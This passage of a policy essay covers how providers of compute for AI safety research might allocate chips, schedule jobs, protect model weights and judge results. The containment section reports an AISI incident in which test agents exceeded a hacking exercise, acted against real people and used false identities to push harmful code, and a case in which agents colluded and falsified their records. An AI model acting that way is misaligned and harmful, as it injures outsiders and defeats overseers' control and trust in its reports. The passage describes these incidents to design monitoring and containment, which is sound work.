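where $x$ and $s$ are the shares of compute in capability and safety research, $x_0$ and $s_0$ are their starting values, and $\chi$ is how much a unit of safety compute adds to capability, compared with a unit of capability compute. Gan sets $\chi$ at 0.2 and starts with 50 per cent of compute in capability research and 5 per cent in safety. Raising the safety share to 14.5 per cent at customers' expense then speeds up capability research by only 1.8 per cent. Even if $\chi$ were 1, so that safety compute advanced capability just as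 much, the increase would be about 8 per cent.

In Gan's main scenario, this larger safety share cuts the chance of losing control of AI from 75 to 58.1 per cent without spillover, and to 58.7 per cent with it. Spillover therefore cancels only 0.6 of the 16.9 percentage points gained. This is somewhat reassuring, but Gan assumed the spillover value of 0.2 rather than measuring it. The formula also treats spillover as a small, steady flow, whereas the worry about outside research is that every lab will copy a single idea.

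Gan assumes that the regulator can see how much compute goes to safety. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and doubts that a real regulator could separate the two. It proposes instead that labs be required to publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A lab that used this compute for capability research would then be paying for work that its rivals could also use. The requirement would start at perhaps 5 per cent of a lab's compute, which would be tolerable even if all of it went to capability research. Labs could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

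A publication rule would not restrain outside groups the way it would restrain a lab, because a lab loses its advantage when it publishes a better training method, while an academic who publishes one gains citations and job offers. A provider of outside compute therefore needs someone to assess how easily a frontier lab could use a project's results to train a stronger model. That person should look hardest at projects whose results a lab could use very easily, even if they need only a few GPU-hours.

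Some people want to deliberately speed up the capabilities that would help AI systems do alignment research. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that this should not be a priority now. Models will probably become good at research as they become more capable in general, but nobody yet knows how to make them trustworthy enough to do it unsupervised. A compute provider that agreed would turn down a project to make models better at designing experiments, and accept one on detecting whether an AI system had sabotaged its research results.

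### Choosing among the projects

Reviewing a proposal costs money, so very small requests may not be worth reviewing at all. Suppose a share $q$ of proposals are worthless, reviewers catch a share $d$ of those, and each review costs $r$. Review saves more than it costs only if the request is worth more than

$$V = \frac{r}{qd}$$

If 30 per cent of proposals are worthless, reviewers catch half of them, and two reviewers each spend an hour at $150, review saves more than it costs only for requests above $2,000. That is about 730 H100-hours at the October 2026 price, enough for hundreds of short fine-tuning runs. The true threshold is higher, because applicants spend time too and reviewers sometimes reject good work.

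For larger requests, expert reviewers can catch a flawed design before it wastes a month on 100 chips. But expert review is slow, and unsuccessful applicants spend a lot of time on proposals. If each of the 800 applications to AISI's Alignment Project took 20 hours to write, applicants spent about 270 hours for every award. Reviewers may also share blind spots, and a newcomer with a good idea may not know how to write the kind of proposal they expect.

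Choosing by track record takes much less time, since the provider only has to check what applicants have already done. But it tends to give compute to people who could have got it somewhere else. A student can't build a record of large experiments without first getting the chips to run them.

Providers can help applicants build a track record by starting them on small grants. NSF's ACCESS programme has four tiers. According to Idle Words, the smallest needs no proposal, the next needs one page, and the two largest need three and ten pages, which a panel reviews. Graduate students can lead projects only in the two smallest tiers. By the time a team asks for a large grant, it can show working code and say how many GPU-hours each run took. This approach suits fine-tuning studies better than research on large models, where a small trial may reveal little.

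A lottery would save reviewers from ranking proposals that are about equally good. They would reject unsound proposals and draw the winners from the rest, so a newcomer whose proposal passed would have the same chance as a famous professor. If AISI had drawn its 60 awards by lot from its shortlist of 101, each proposal would have had a 59 per cent chance, but AISI would have risked missing the best one. A provider could reduce that risk by funding a few outstanding proposals first and drawing lots for the remaining places.

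Under open access, researchers don't have to submit proposals to get compute. A research commons proposed in 2026 would give members of a defined research community free compute, datasets and fine-tuned models without making them prove that they deserved them. The argument is that researchers know more about what they need than a committee does, and that an open system would reach people who would never apply for a grant. Critics replied that most of the resources would go to projects the funder didn't approve of. The person who proposed the commons accepted that it would need limits on each person's use and on the type of work.

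An equal ration limits the damage any one person can do but doesn't stop people from using it for work other than safety. An 80-chip cluster running 70 per cent of the time supplies about 490,000 GPU-hours a year, or 490 each for 1,000 people. That is plenty for a fine-tuning study, but 32 people would have to pool their rations to train one model of the size used in the biology-filtering study. If half the members worked on something else, each hour of safety research would cost the funder twice as much. The provider would also have to check identities to stop people from registering under several names.

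| Method | Delay (rough estimate) | Most likely mistake | Effect on newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Weeks to months | Rejecting unfamiliar ideas | They compete with people who write better proposals |
| Track record | Days | Funding people who could get chips elsewhere | Almost none get in |
| Small grants, then larger ones | Days at first, months for large grants | Dropping ideas that only work at a large scale | They can start at once but wait longer for large grants |
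| Lottery among sound proposals | Weeks | Missing the best proposal | Same chance as anyone who passes the check |
| Open access | Hours or days | Supplying work unrelated to safety | They get in but can't run large projects |

I would use open access for requests below a few hundred GPU-hours, a short proposal for several thousand, and expert review for anything larger, with a lottery to decide close cases. Even a serious mistake on a small request would waste little compute, and the experts would have time to read the largest proposals properly.

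### Sharing a cluster through a queue

Once a provider has chosen its users, they will often want more chips than it has. Most academic clusters deal with this through fair-share, which, as on the Center for AI Safety's cluster, puts recent heavy users further back. A common version of the formula is

$$F = 2^{-U/S}$$

where $S$ is the group's share of the cluster and $U$ is its share of recent use. Renfro (2020), in *FairShare*, explains that scores run from 0 to 1, and that a score above 0.5 means a group has used less than its share.

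Suppose groups A and B each have half of a cluster, but A has used 8,000 of the last 10,000 GPU-hours. A's score is $2^{-0.8/0.5}$, or about 0.33, and B's is $2^{-0.2/0.5}$, or about 0.76. If the scheduler multiplies each score by 10,000 and adds 50 points for every hour a job has waited, A's job starts with about 3,300 points and B's with about 7,580. A's job would have to wait about 86 hours longer than B's to rank ahead of it. But if B has nothing in the queue, A can use all the idle chips immediately. The University of Surrey's *Job priority and “Fairshare”* notes that fair-share changes the order of jobs without stopping any of them.

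On Arizona State University's supercomputer, the weight of past usage halves every week, according to ASU's *Slurm Fairshare Score*. Suppose the same half-life applies in the example, and A runs nothing for a week while B uses 3,000 GPU-hours. A's 8,000 hours now count as 4,000. B's earlier 2,000 hours count as 1,000, and its new hours, counted at full weight for simplicity, bring its total to 4,000 as well, so both groups have a score of 0.5.

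The formula doesn't determine how large each group's share should be. At the Kempner Institute, 70 per cent of the cluster goes to its directors, its investigators and the associate faculty who have contributed money to it. Research fellows get 11 per cent, graduate students 12, other associate faculty 6 and some undergraduates 1. Faculty can increase their share by contributing at least $300,000, but this doesn't let them jump the queue. These shares depend mostly on people's positions and financial contributions, which is understandable for a university institute. A safety cluster could use the same formula but set shares by project and reserve some for newcomers.

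Fair-share scheduling works badly for a project that needs hundreds of chips at once. The Kempner Institute lets researchers reserve a block of chips for special projects that need more computing than other Harvard machines can freely provide. These projects also get help from the institute's engineers and permission to run jobs for longer than usual. The institute may pause reservations or schedule them outside the two weeks before a major conference deadline. It can also limit how many chips some users, such as undergraduates, hold at once and how long their jobs run.

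Those time limits make reservations waste less compute, because the scheduler has to empty the chips before a reserved job can start. Suppose a large job needs 128 chips that are all running 48-hour jobs, begun at different times. Each chip stands idle from the end of its own job until the last one finishes, for an average of 24 hours. This wastes 3,072 GPU-hours, about a fifth of what one of the biology-filtering runs used. With a 12-hour limit, the waste would fall to 768 GPU-hours. The scheduler can also fill some of the gaps with very short jobs.

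### Protecting weights and containing models

A facility that holds only public open-weight models doesn't need to keep them secret. If a lab lends it a closed model, or a team trains a model to behave dangerously, the facility has to stop people from copying the weights. Limiting how fast data can leave the facility helps. At one megabyte a second, a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would take 39 hours to copy, which gives staff time to notice. Most experiments produce far smaller results, so the limit should rarely delay them much.

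This limit does much less to protect models fine-tuned with LoRA. The weights LoRA adds might take up just over a gigabyte, which someone could copy in about 19 minutes and attach to a public model at home. For a model trained to help with weapons or hacking, the facility would have to control who can read the files and have someone check what leaves.

A model trained to flatter its users needs very little protection by comparison, so the rules should depend on what the model can do, not on whether a team made it misbehave on purpose. Teams should still label any deliberately faulty model clearly and store it separately, because another group might otherwise load it from a shared folder by mistake and build a study on it.

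Agents need stronger controls because they can act while nobody is watching. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on hacking exercises (*Incident Report*, 2026). In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions on the internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to try to persuade its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

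Nine of the 10 runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, and one used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35. The rate of about a fifth for Mythos 5 is unreliable because most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left online. AISI doesn't know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

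Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports that the agents did not break out of their sandbox, the isolated machine that contains a test. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. In some runs, faulty instructions made the agent think it could not solve the exercise within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in other runs. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI's technical account lists five possible contributing factors.

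AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of finding the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Its general security system noticed unusual traffic, and nothing was watching the tests themselves. AISI now plans to monitor tests live, justify any internet access and check that each task has a proper solution. Together with the Hugging Face attack, in which supposedly isolated agents worked together and some falsified their records, this suggests what a shared facility should provide for agent tests:

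- no internet access at the start, with local copies of common software and access to other sites only when a team can justify it
- a monitor outside the agent's machine that can stop a run
- a clean machine for every run, with no way to reach other projects' files or agents
- a check by someone outside the team that the agent can complete the task within the rules
- records in storage that agents can't change
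- a person with authority to stop a test at any hour and warn anyone it has affected

Covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 full-time staff, or $840,000 a year at $200,000 each. Renting 80 H100s for a year at the October 2026 price costs about $1.9 million, so a small provider could spend nearly half as much on round-the-clock staff as on chips. Automatic shutdown and staff on call from home would reduce the cost, but a small provider would probably still do better to send tests of agents' hacking skills to a specialised facility and keep its own machines for fine-tuning and interpretability.

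### Judging whether a programme worked

Providers usually count papers. The Center for AI Safety does, and the Kempner Institute asks faculty for an annual list of publications, with links to the code and data. Such lists help others check the work, but a count gives a major discovery and a minor extension the same weight. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which compares three companies' published research, calls this the biggest fault of its analysis. Gan's model measures safety knowledge by how much it reduces risk, not by publications. Nobody can measure risk reduction for a single project, but a provider can find out whether another team reproduced the result or a developer changed a model because of it.

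A lottery gives the provider a good way to estimate how much of the work its users would have done anyway with other compute, because only chance determines which applicants win. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of 101 sound proposals win compute. A year later, 45 of the 60 winners and 25 of the 41 losers have finished their projects. The completion rates are 75 and 61 per cent, so the programme made about eight extra projects possible, not 45. If the programme cost $3 million, it spent about $360,000 for each extra project, compared with $67,000 for each project the winners finished.

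With so few projects, the 14-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so a provider would need to combine several rounds before drawing a firm conclusion. It should also compare what the two groups produced. Applicants who lost but still finished their projects may have used smaller models or fewer random seeds, in which case the compute improved the winners' evidence even though it didn't determine whether the projects happened.

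Providers that don't use a lottery can ask applicants what they will do if they get no compute, then check a year later what the rejected applicants did. The later check is more reliable, because applicants have a reason to say they would give up. If most of the rejected teams ran the same experiments on their universities' machines, the provider should look for people who don't have that option.
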